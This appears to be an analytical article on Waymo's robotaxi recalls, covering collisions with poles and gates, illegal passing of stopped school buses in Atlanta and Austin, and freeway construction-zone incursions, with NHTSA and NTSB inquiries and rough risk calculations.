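Each change also guards against some of the other's failures. An edge on the map keeps the car away from a pole whatever its score, but it doesn't help with a pole that Waymo failed to map or that a utility company installed last week. A better score protects the car from unmapped poles, but only if the perception system recognizes them. If each safeguard missed one pole in 100, and the misses were unrelated, both would miss only one pole in 10,000. But the misses might well be related. For instance, both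 the people or software making the map and the car's perception system could miss a pole covered in ivy.

Waymo updated the software between 29 May and 3 June, and by 6 June every affected car was using the new map. The recall covered 672 cars, the entire fleet, according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*.

### Chains and gates

The pole update did not end collisions with other fixed objects. Waymo's May 2025 recall report on chains and gates describes 16 such collisions, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had identified seven that occurred between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024, and Waymo then supplied information on nine more that occurred between 28 February and 11 December 2024.

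Waymo did not say whether the fault was in detection or in the software's response. Chains and gates pose problems that a wooden pole does not, and some could affect detection.

A chain can be thin enough to fit between a lidar's beams. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, the gaps between them are about 3.5 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres and about 10 centimetres at 30 metres, so a taut chain 2 centimetres thick could hang between two beams at either distance. (These figures are illustrative and do not describe Waymo's lidar.) Most chains sag, so some beams would hit parts of the chain, and the cameras might pick it up too. But the lidar would give the software only a few scattered points to interpret, and if the software discarded them as noise, the planner would have no object to avoid.

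A gate is much easier to detect, but it moves. If it stood open when Waymo mapped the driveway, the map would show a clear route, and the software would have to override the map when the gate was shut. NHTSA seems to have had this problem in mind in its second letter to Waymo, of 11 June 2024. The agency asked how Waymo limited the effect on its cars of traffic control devices moved after the initial mapping, and how it made sure that the cars were authorised to drive near or inside gated property. NHTSA counted gates and chains as traffic control devices wherever they controlled traffic on private property open to the cars, so a car that drove into such a chain had also failed to obey a traffic control device.

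Waymo said its internal safety processes had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement, and that it was updating its software when NHTSA's inquiry began. If so, Waymo knew of the weakness while its driverless cars kept carrying passengers, and a failure to notice it does not explain why the fix came two years after the first listed collision. Waymo may have judged the risk low enough to keep driving in the meantime. The lack of injuries partly supports that judgement, though a chain at windscreen height could do far more harm than one that catches the bumper.

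Waymo released the update it treated as the remedy on 7 November 2024, and it reached the whole fleet by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened during that rollout, on 11 December. Waymo did not say whether that car already had the new software. The recall covered 1,212 cars, and Waymo told Wessling (2025, *Waymo updates 1,200+ robotaxis in software recall*) that the recall did not affect any vehicles then on the road.

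Waymo said only that the update had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, and at least one similar collision followed. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), filed under the agency's Standing General Order, describes a car at the entrance to a Los Angeles parking lot in July 2025. The car stopped for a closed barrier arm, then moved forward and touched it at a recorded speed of 2 mph. The car had evidently detected the barrier, since it stopped, so the fault more likely lay in what the software did next.

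### From 22 incidents to a closed inquiry

NHTSA had opened its inquiry, PE24016, on 13 May 2024, eight days before the pole crash. The agency was scrutinising automated driving more closely, and Fortune (2024) reported that it had opened at least four investigations in a month into vehicles that could do some or all of the driving themselves.

NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) describes the 22 incidents on the original list, which included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. In other incidents, cars appeared to disobey traffic controls, some by entering construction zones. A few incidents happened with a test driver on board, moments after the automated system had disengaged.

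Ten days later, NHTSA sent Waymo a longer list with nine more incidents, including the pole crash, which had happened two days earlier. The agency did not yet have a crash report number for it and cited a YouTube video instead. According to Koopman, the video included an interview with the passenger who had been waiting for the car. NHTSA wrote in the letter that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", but did not specify which ones. The description fits a wooden pole better than a thin chain, but a driver approaching a private driveway would be expected to look out for chains too.

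That remark implies a different standard from the one Waymo preferred. The company wrote that it had discussed with NHTSA how to evaluate the "comparative risk" of autonomous vehicles, which presumably meant comparing their overall crash record with that of human drivers. A fleet could do very well in that comparison and still hit things that hardly any attentive person would hit. NHTSA did collect the data needed to calculate rates. In its June letter, the agency asked for the miles Waymo's cars had driven each month from July 2021 to June 2024, with and without a human supervisor on board. But it also asked for the cause of each incident, however rare.

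Shepardson reported that NHTSA cited the two recalls when it closed the inquiry on 25 July 2025. By then the agency had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

The two recall reports account for only 17 collisions, one with a pole and 16 with chains, gates and similar barriers. Even if all 17 are among the 109, neither report counted the other 92 crashes. Some may have involved parked vehicles, which NHTSA had named when it opened the inquiry. Many may have been trivial, because the June letter had asked about any contact with a stationary object or vehicle that could reasonably lead to property damage. Still, the recalls settled much less of the inquiry than its closure might suggest. They also did not cover construction zones, and Waymo recalled its software over those the following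 year.

Waymo filed the chain and gate recall six months after releasing the fix and about ten weeks before NHTSA closed its inquiry. It did not say whether the agency had asked for the recall. Cruise was more open about a similar case. In August 2024, it told NHTSA that the agency had requested a recall to close a separate inquiry into cars that braked too hard, and that it was filing one although it disagreed with the agency's conclusion.

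### The cost of stopping for everything

If Waymo responded to the pole crash by giving every object a high damage score, its cars would stop for plastic bags and fallen leaves, and another vehicle would eventually rear-end one. This is the usual reason for letting a car drive over some objects, though Waymo has not said that it explains the pole's score. NHTSA's inquiries into sudden braking by Cruise and Zoox, another robotaxi company, show how dangerous an unnecessary stop can be.

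The Zoox inquiry began three days before Waymo's. NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that hard braking by Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users (which include motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians), and three caused injuries.

Zoox described two of them in its recall chronology. In Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, one of its test cars braked harder than necessary for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the back of the car. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and moved across its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. Both cars had safety drivers. Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect because such situations were unlikely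 and not severe, but it filed a recall in March 2025.

The inquiry into Cruise used more data. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports that investigators analysed 7,632 hard braking events and found that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), which covered 1,194 cars, lists three possible reasons for the braking. The software could mispredict the path of somebody following closely, the sensors could lose precision because that person was so close, or the software could respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead.

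Across the two inquiries, seven of 14 crashes caused injuries, while none of Waymo's 17 collisions with the pole, chains and gates did. The numbers are small, and NHTSA was looking for different things in each inquiry. But the difference makes sense, because a motorcyclist who hits a braking car has far less protection than a passenger whose car hits a gate at low speed.

The evidence on bags and leaves is weaker. Both collisions that Zoox described began with a misjudged road user, and most of the causes Cruise listed also involved one. Cruise's "perceived risk ahead" could have been litter, but the company did not say so. The inquiries therefore support the general claim that false stops injure people, but they do not show that litter is a common cause of those stops.

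The hard braking figures do not justify a low score for a pole either. One crash per 763 hard braking events is a risk of about 0.13 per cent per event. If a rear-end crash is ten times as harmful as hitting a solid object, braking is the better choice whenever the chance that the object is solid exceeds 1.3 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because NHTSA counted every hard braking event above certain thresholds, whether or not the braking was appropriate. But if the software has correctly identified an object as a utility pole, the chance that it is solid is close to 100 per cent, and no plausible correction to the estimate would make driving on the better choice.

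Objects that really are light can also cause harm. In Los Angeles in December 2024, a Waymo car hit a plastic crate at 16 mph and knocked it into the next lane, where a scooter's front tyre struck it and the rider fell, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) on the collision. That same month, debris lodged in another Waymo car's wheel well in Culver City and caught fire as the car drove on, according to the company's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) on the fire. Waymo did not say in either case whether the software chose to drive on or failed to recognise the object. The crate would probably count as drivable under the patent's definition, which considers only damage to the car, but the rider's fall is a good reason to count harm to other people as well.

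The risk of a false stop also depends on where the car is. On a fast road with a motorcycle close behind, braking hard for a bag could kill somebody. At 8 mph in an alley, a car that is already pulling over can stop in less than two metres, and anyone behind it has reason to expect it to stop. The software could therefore be much more cautious about unfamiliar objects when parking than when driving at speed, even if it gave them the same damage score.

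## Stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, but then drove on while children were still getting on or off. None of the cars hit a child. School districts in Atlanta and Austin counted more than 30 illegal passes between May 2025 and January 2026. Waymo recalled its software to fix one cause, but the violations continued after every car had the update.

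### The bus in Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a school bus at a right angle from a side street. Students were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and had extended its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the left side. It had also extended its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk where the driver can see them.

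NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then turned right briefly to clear the front corner of the bus. It turned left across the front of the bus, passing the crossing arm near the students, and turned left again to drive down the road past the bus's whole left side, including the stop arm.

A phone video of this spread online, and on 17 October NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE25013), the first stage of a defect investigation. The agency had evidence of only this one incident, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

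The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas has cameras on its buses that film passing vehicles, and they had been recording Waymo's cars since August. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported these cars. The district found the pattern only when the news from Atlanta prompted it to review its videos.

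Waymo told the Austin television station KXAN that, in the Atlanta incident, the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and the car kept a safe distance from the children. NewsNation published KXAN's report as *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, so the blocked view may explain why the car set off. It doesn't explain as well why the car kept going, because turning across the front of the bus should have brought the signals into view.

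### Why a waiting car drove on

According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA of 10 December 2025, the car first slows or stops for the school bus. While the car waits, the system uses its predictions to assess whether the car is holding up a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or a school bus. If the result is yes, the car moves off to get out of the way, even though the school bus still has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

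In the recalled software, the rule to get out of the way took precedence over the duty to wait for a school bus. That rule is sensible in most places. For example, a robotaxi should move if it has stopped where a city bus needs to swing wide around a corner.

The rule already existed, but the trouble began with the August release, which changed the prediction method and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software then began to treat Waymo cars waiting at school buses as obstructions. Waymo did not say what the new method predicted. It may have predicted that a stopped school bus was about to pull out, in which case a car near the front of the bus would count as an obstacle.

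Waymo's description also covers cases where the car is holding up "another priority vehicle" rather than the school bus, such as a city bus that has pulled up behind it. Even a perfect forecast would show that the car is holding up the city bus, but the law requires both to wait. A better forecast alone would therefore not have prevented every violation of this kind.

This may be why Waymo described its remedy as a change in priorities. With the new software, the car no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo did not say whether it also reversed the change to prediction.

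The order of the two rules may have been wrong for a long time, but it made no difference as long as the software rarely concluded that a car waiting at a school bus was in the way. If so, the August release made the cars behave worse by exposing an existing weakness in their priorities, which Waymo then fixed.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing "increased rates" of its cars passing buses that had their stop arms out. The phrase suggests that this had sometimes happened before. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out the change as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

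The earliest event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident, but it is unclear whether they were the same event. Waymo said its own monitoring had found a car that slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded. NHTSA said the Atlanta car stopped before proceeding, and that the agency learned of the incident from the media.

### Setting the counts side by side

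Waymo and the two districts counted different things over different periods.

| Who counted | What | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations tied to the recalled fault | 12 | 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin ISD | Violations | 12 | August to 29 October 2025 |
| Austin ISD | Violations | 19 | 19 August to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin ISD | Violations | 24 | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 |
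| Austin ISD | Tickets | 25 | August 2025 to early March 2026 |
| Atlanta Public Schools | Violations | 6 | May to 11 November 2025 |
| Atlanta Public Schools | Violations | 9 | May 2025 to late January 2026 |

The first two rows show the same number by coincidence. Waymo's 12 citations run until mid-November, while Austin's first 12 violations include some from the start of the school year. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 violations, and Ekbatani (2026) reported the 24 in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The six Atlanta cases come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025), and the nine from Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

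By mid-November the two districts had counted 25 violations. The Austin district mailed tickets for its 19, and the Atlanta police sent Waymo six notices, each with a $1,000 fine. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the recalled fault, leaving at least 13 that it did not. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the 19 there would still need another explanation.

The recalled fault cannot explain some of the violations, because Atlanta's count begins in May, three months before the faulty release existed. The cause of the Austin violations between 20 August and mid-September is less clear, because a few cars may have received the release early. But Waymo found no event from the fault before 22 September. The company has not said what made its cars pass buses earlier in the year.

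The videos also suggest more than one cause. The recall report describes cars that were "stopped or stopping" for the bus and then proceeded too soon. Many videos fit this description, and KXAN reported that some cars stopped briefly and went around the bus seconds later. But KXAN also found cars that did not stop at all, and others that drove past the first stop arm, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second arm. The cars that halted beside the bus probably recognised its signals late, which looks more like a weakness in perception than a conflict between two rules.

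In at least three of the six Atlanta videos, the car crossed a double yellow line to go around the bus. In the rest, it slowed or stopped briefly and then carried on. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for the Austin district, told Ekbatani that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not even stop.

These counts are probably too low, because a district finds only the incidents that its bus cameras record. Austin ISD has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents, but that doesn't mean much unless we know how many of its buses have cameras.

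### Violations during the rollout and after it

The Austin district first wrote to Waymo on 29 October, asking it to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines. On 5 November Waymo replied that it had made "certain software updates" to improve its cars' behaviour around school buses. According to the recall report, Waymo began the rollout that day and did not finish it until 17 November.

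Two weeks later, Austin ISD wrote again in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district counted five violations since Waymo's assurance and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". KXAN dated the most recent to 14 November, so all five happened during the rollout, and the cars involved may still have been running the old software. The violations show that Waymo gave its assurance too early, but not that the fix had failed.

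Later violations are better evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reported one on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said students were boarding and the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car passed it. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* listed further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. (The 13th was a Saturday, so that date is probably off by a day.) On 19 December, according to Blad, a Waymo car moved through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to the bus. The NTSB's preliminary report adds a violation on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

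That makes six in Austin after the rollout. Added to the earlier 19, they match the 25 tickets that The Texas Tribune (2026) says the district had issued by March. The counts don't fully agree, since Blad gave a total of 23 in late January. In Atlanta, the count rose by three between early December and late January.

It is hard to tell from the Austin numbers whether the fix reduced violations much. The district put the average before the fix at 1.5 violations a week. Allowing three weeks for holidays, there were a little over five school weeks from 18 November to 14 January, so the old rate would have produced about eight violations. The cameras recorded six. If violations happen at random, an unchanged rate would give six or fewer about a third of the time. The fix may well have removed the fault it targeted, and other causes could still have kept the total fairly high.

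The district's count of violations seems to have stopped rising after 14 January. At the earlier rate, the next seven school weeks would have added roughly ten more, and chance alone would almost never result in none. If the 25 tickets are the same as the 25 violations, something improved the cars' behaviour in Austin about two months after Waymo finished installing the recall remedy.

### The request to stop at school hours

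In its letter of 20 November, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district wanted an answer by the end of the day. The letter described a car that passed a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The car then drove through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped.

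The district had asked Waymo to restrict operations for just over eight hours a day. Four days later Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. In her email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), she also asked whether Waymo had a software fix and would file a recall for it. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December.

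Waymo kept operating during school hours. Pickford told Fox 7 Austin that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined the request. When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Blad reported that the Atlanta district also asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pickup and drop-off hours.

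The disagreement was partly about what makes an illegal pass dangerous. Waymo told KXAN that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path, and said in the recall report that the sensors were fully able to detect pedestrians while a car drove past a bus. That is a fair point about children the car can see, but the law makes drivers wait because a child hidden from both drivers and lidar can step out from in front of the bus. If a child appears 5 metres ahead and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if it was travelling below 6.3 metres per second, or about 14 mph, even with no reaction delay.

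Something similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, though apparently without a school bus. A child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

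In December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Hafezizadeh said Waymo brought two cars and he supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. His staff spent four hours doing whatever Waymo's staff asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he told Ekbatani.

Waymo described the session as data collection, and The Texas Tribune reported that its apparent goal was to help the cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals. The recalled fault could occur without any failure to recognise a signal, because the cars had already slowed or stopped for the bus. If Waymo needed more examples of flashing lights and stop arms in December, it probably suspected that recognition was a separate problem.

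Pickford also questioned whether tickets had any effect on the company. He told the Tribune that Waymo had paid each one on time, which seems to conflict with the outstanding fines in the October letter. He said human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us."

### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

The best-documented violation happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, and the NTSB reconstructed it from video. A school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

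An empty Waymo car coming the other way in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car set off again and passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, only one of them Waymo's.

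This sequence shows no sign of the recalled fault. The car stopped and stayed stopped until a person gave it false information, which caused it to leave. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it moved to get out of another vehicle's way.

The NTSB has not said why the agent answered no. The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so it is unclear which part the agent got wrong. Four drivers had passed the bus by then, which may have led the agent to think there was no need to stop.

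The software's role deserves as much attention as the agent's, because it had enough evidence of a school bus to stop the car and query the agent, yet it let the car proceed after a single "No". A wrong "No" is more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", since it sends the car past children instead of making it wait needlessly until the bus leaves. The software could reasonably require more evidence before accepting a "No", for instance by having another agent confirm it or by keeping the car still for as long as its cameras detect a stop arm.

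NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in the first question of *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which the software or an agent could decide that a car may proceed. The agency also asked for video of any remote assistance involved in an incident. It sent the request on 3 December, and Waymo's response was due on 20 January, eight days after the agent in Novi gave the wrong answer.

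### How do human drivers compare?

Waymo mainly defended its record by saying that human drivers are worse. In a statement of 23 January 2026, quoted by Blad, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week. He said Waymo was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers". The company had told Fox Business in December that its updates had made the cars better than human drivers. Its Safety Board had also looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall.

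Human drivers often pass school buses illegally, as the drivers of the five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street did. An association of state school transportation directors estimates from surveys that American drivers do this 42 million times a year.

But a comparison needs rates, and Waymo published none. Each rate is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of encounters with a stopped school bus. "Thousands" a week is too vague to calculate Waymo's rate, and a national total of illegal passes is not enough to calculate the rate for human drivers.

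KXAN reported that the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August, of which Waymo's 19 would be about one in 350. If Waymo's cars made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they passed illegally less often than the average driver, and if they made up less, they passed more often. Ekbatani's article, however, gives a little over 7,000 illegal passes for a whole year. Spread evenly over 36 school weeks, that would be about 2,500 in the period when Waymo had 19, and the break-even share would be about one in 130. Without knowing how many bus encounters involved a Waymo car, one can't tell whether the company did better or worse than the average driver.

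In its December letter, NHTSA required Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. If Waymo's claim is right, publishing those figures would be an easy way to support it.

Even if the rate were favourable, the average driver might not be the right standard, because that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or willing to break the law. The same question arose with the pole.

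### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency will also determine what caused the incidents after the remedy. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating its cars.

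This is hard to reconcile with the districts' counts of 25 violations before that date and about nine after it. NHTSA may know of many later incidents that no district has published, or it may have left out many of the earlier ones. The agency has kept its total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, and lists only eight citations from the Austin district. NHTSA also looked for a wider range of incidents than the districts did. In its December letter, it asked about any car that passed a bus preparing to load passengers, even before the stop arm was fully out.

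The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas nearly a year passed between the end of the rollout and the opening of the query. At a constant weekly rate, most violations would have come after the fix, so the majority after it does not show that the cars got worse. But if Waymo had removed the only cause, there should have been hardly any violations after the fix.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The Austin count is consistent with this, having apparently levelled off by then. But citations are an incomplete measure because they depend on cameras and on police who can ticket a car with no driver, and because schools close for much of the summer. NHTSA can demand a new or wider recall if it finds the remedy inadequate.

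The NTSB's investigation is also still open. Its March 2026 preliminary report gave no probable cause for the 12 January violation or the others in Austin, and the board intends to issue safety recommendations.

A school bus with its signals on was a single triggering condition, but it could lead to an illegal pass by Waymo's cars for several reasons. One was the rule against holding up other vehicles, and another was a wrong answer from a person in Michigan. The passes in Atlanta in May must have had some other cause. Waymo's November update was aimed mainly at the rule about holding up other vehicles, so its cars could keep illegally passing school buses even if the update worked as designed.

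## Closed freeway lanes in 2026: incidents before and after a recall

NHTSA's May 2024 inquiry into Waymo listed cases of cars entering construction zones, but it ended without a recall over that problem. Those incidents probably happened on slower roads. Waymo did not offer freeway trips in Los Angeles, for example, until November 2025, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). On a freeway, the same mistake can put a car among road workers at 65 mph. Between April and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of freeway at least 24 times, and the company tried three times to stop this.

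### Thirteen incursions in Phoenix and the Bay Area

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. It happened five more times on 19 April. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the cars had not recognised the signs and that the construction was "pre-planned". A robotaxi company can in principle find out about a planned closure and route its cars around it, so they don't have to recognise the signs.

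Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Waymo did not say when it lifted the restrictions or whether they applied outside Phoenix.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction. They drove in from an open lane, between the cones, and had not used a closed ramp. A list of closed ramps would not have kept them out, because the cars needed data on which lanes were closed.

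Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, described a similar incident that month, in which a Waymo car carrying a San Francisco couple accelerated through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reported that Waymo offered three free rides to a rider who had expected to die. None of the 13 incidents led to a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

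The committee met the day after the Bay Area incidents and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had identified and dealt with the root causes.

### Why a car would drive between cones

Waymo said that in the Bay Area incidents its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Cones are harder to interpret than a wall because the gaps between them are wide enough to drive through. Suppose they stand 40 metres apart along the edge of a closed lane, and a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide is travelling at 29 metres per second (65 mph). To cross the line without touching a cone, the car has to move sideways by its own width within 35 metres, which it covers in 1.2 seconds. Midway through an ordinary four-second lane change, a car moves sideways just fast enough to do this. The software has to interpret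 the row of cones as a boundary, because a planner that treated each cone as a separate obstacle would find a clear path into the closed lane.

The other explanation is that the software may recognize the closure but the planner gives it too little weight. Waymo did not name the "other freeway hazards", but lane closures create many, such as queues that slow suddenly and drivers who merge late. The closed lane alongside is often empty for long stretches, so the planner could steer the car into it to avoid a hazard.

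An invented example shows how the two weaknesses could act separately or together. The planner rates the expected harm of staying in its lane near a hazard at 5. It calculates the expected harm of moving over by multiplying the probability that the next lane is closed by a penalty for entering a closed lane, then chooses the option with the lower figure. In this example, the next lane is closed and the correct penalty is 20.

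| Estimated probability that the lane is closed | Penalty 20 (right) | Penalty 8 (too low) | Penalty 5 (far too low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18: stays | 7.2: stays | 4.5: moves over |
| 0.5 | 10: stays | 4: moves over | 2.5: moves over |
| 0.2 | 4: moves over | 1.6: moves over | 1: moves over |

With the right penalty, the car enters the closed lane only if the software has largely failed to recognise the closure. With a penalty of 5, the car enters even when the software is 90 per cent sure the lane is closed. In the middle of the table, the car enters because of moderate doubt combined with a moderately low penalty, neither of which would be enough alone. Better recognition or a higher penalty would prevent that incursion, but preventing all incursions requires both.

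The recalled school bus software also ranked two sensible rules in the wrong order, but in that case the car had no need to move. On the freeway, a hazard might sometimes justify entering a closed lane, for instance to avoid a crash when nobody is in that lane. Waymo therefore could not forbid its cars from crossing a line of cones, and had to correctly weigh avoiding a hazard against staying out of a closed lane.

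### What the June remedy changed

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. The public copy of the first report is dated 17 June, which would have missed the five-working-day deadline. But NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (NHTSA, 2026) gives the report's date as 12 June, within the limit.

The recall covered 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system and excluded those that couldn't drive on freeways without a driver. The recalled software dated back to 17 March 2022, long before the freeway service in Los Angeles began, so part of the weakness may have existed without causing problems until Waymo began driving in places where it mattered.

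In the first report, Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols", but it gave details in an amended report to NHTSA on 2 July. The new software recognised freeway construction zones better and prioritised them more appropriately over other hazards, which addressed both explanations for the May incidents. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in a construction zone, and responded better to emergency vehicles there.

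Slowing matters because recognition software is imperfect and some cars will still enter the zone. At 65 mph, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 105 metres to stop. At 25 mph it needs about 16 metres, which gives a worker on foot a much better chance. The software also has to slow the car at signs of a possible closure, because the car may be far into the zone before the closure is confirmed. As with braking for litter, slowing for a false alarm raises the risk of a rear-end crash.

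Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote assistance do more for a car that had entered one. Remote assistance is of limited use until the car has slowed down, because a car at 65 mph travels 290 metres in the ten seconds an agent might take to look at the video and respond.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, and every affected car had it by 29 June. The company told NHTSA that it "began to resume" freeway operations on 25 June. The public seems to have waited longer, since Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. Waymo may have started in June with a few cars or without paying passengers.

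### Eleven more incidents in the autumn

Waymo recorded eight more incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to new recall documents reported by Rivers. On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall report quoted by Wilkins. This wording suggests that the update was meant more to keep cars away from closures, perhaps by changing their routes, than to improve how they responded when they reached one. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed with cones for construction.

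This looks like the incident California's regulator described, in which three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. It more likely happened on 9 November, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, places it in the previous week, which began on the 9th. It is unclear whether the three cars had received the 6 November update by then. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the incident to 5 November. If that date were right, the incident would not be evidence about the update.

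The autumn freeway incidents are stronger evidence that a recall fix failed than the school bus violations of November 2025. Several of those violations happened while Waymo was still installing the fix, whereas every car in the June recall had been equipped with the new software for three months before the first freeway incident in October.

The remedy's effect is harder to measure. Waymo listed 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn, a similar rate. But the company had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its fleet and freeway network had grown by the autumn. News reports from May list four freeway markets affected by the pause, and those from November add Austin. A fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars encountered in each period, or at least their freeway miles.

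It is also puzzling that the reported incidents begin on 1 October, because Waymo's cars had been back on the freeways since late July at the latest. At the autumn rate, August and September would have produced about 17 incidents. Incidents come in clusters, so a two-month gap is less surprising than that figure suggests, but it would still be odd if nothing had changed. A later software release could have undone part of the fix, Waymo might have expanded freeway driving in the autumn, or the company might have started its review with October and not counted earlier incidents.

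Unlike the spring recall, the new one covers Waymo's sixth-generation system as well as the fifth. According to Wilkins, the autumn incidents involved both. The two generations have different sensors, so the problem is probably not specific to one set of cameras or lidars. It could come from software that the generations share, or closures could be hard to interpret with any sensors.

### Did the cause change?

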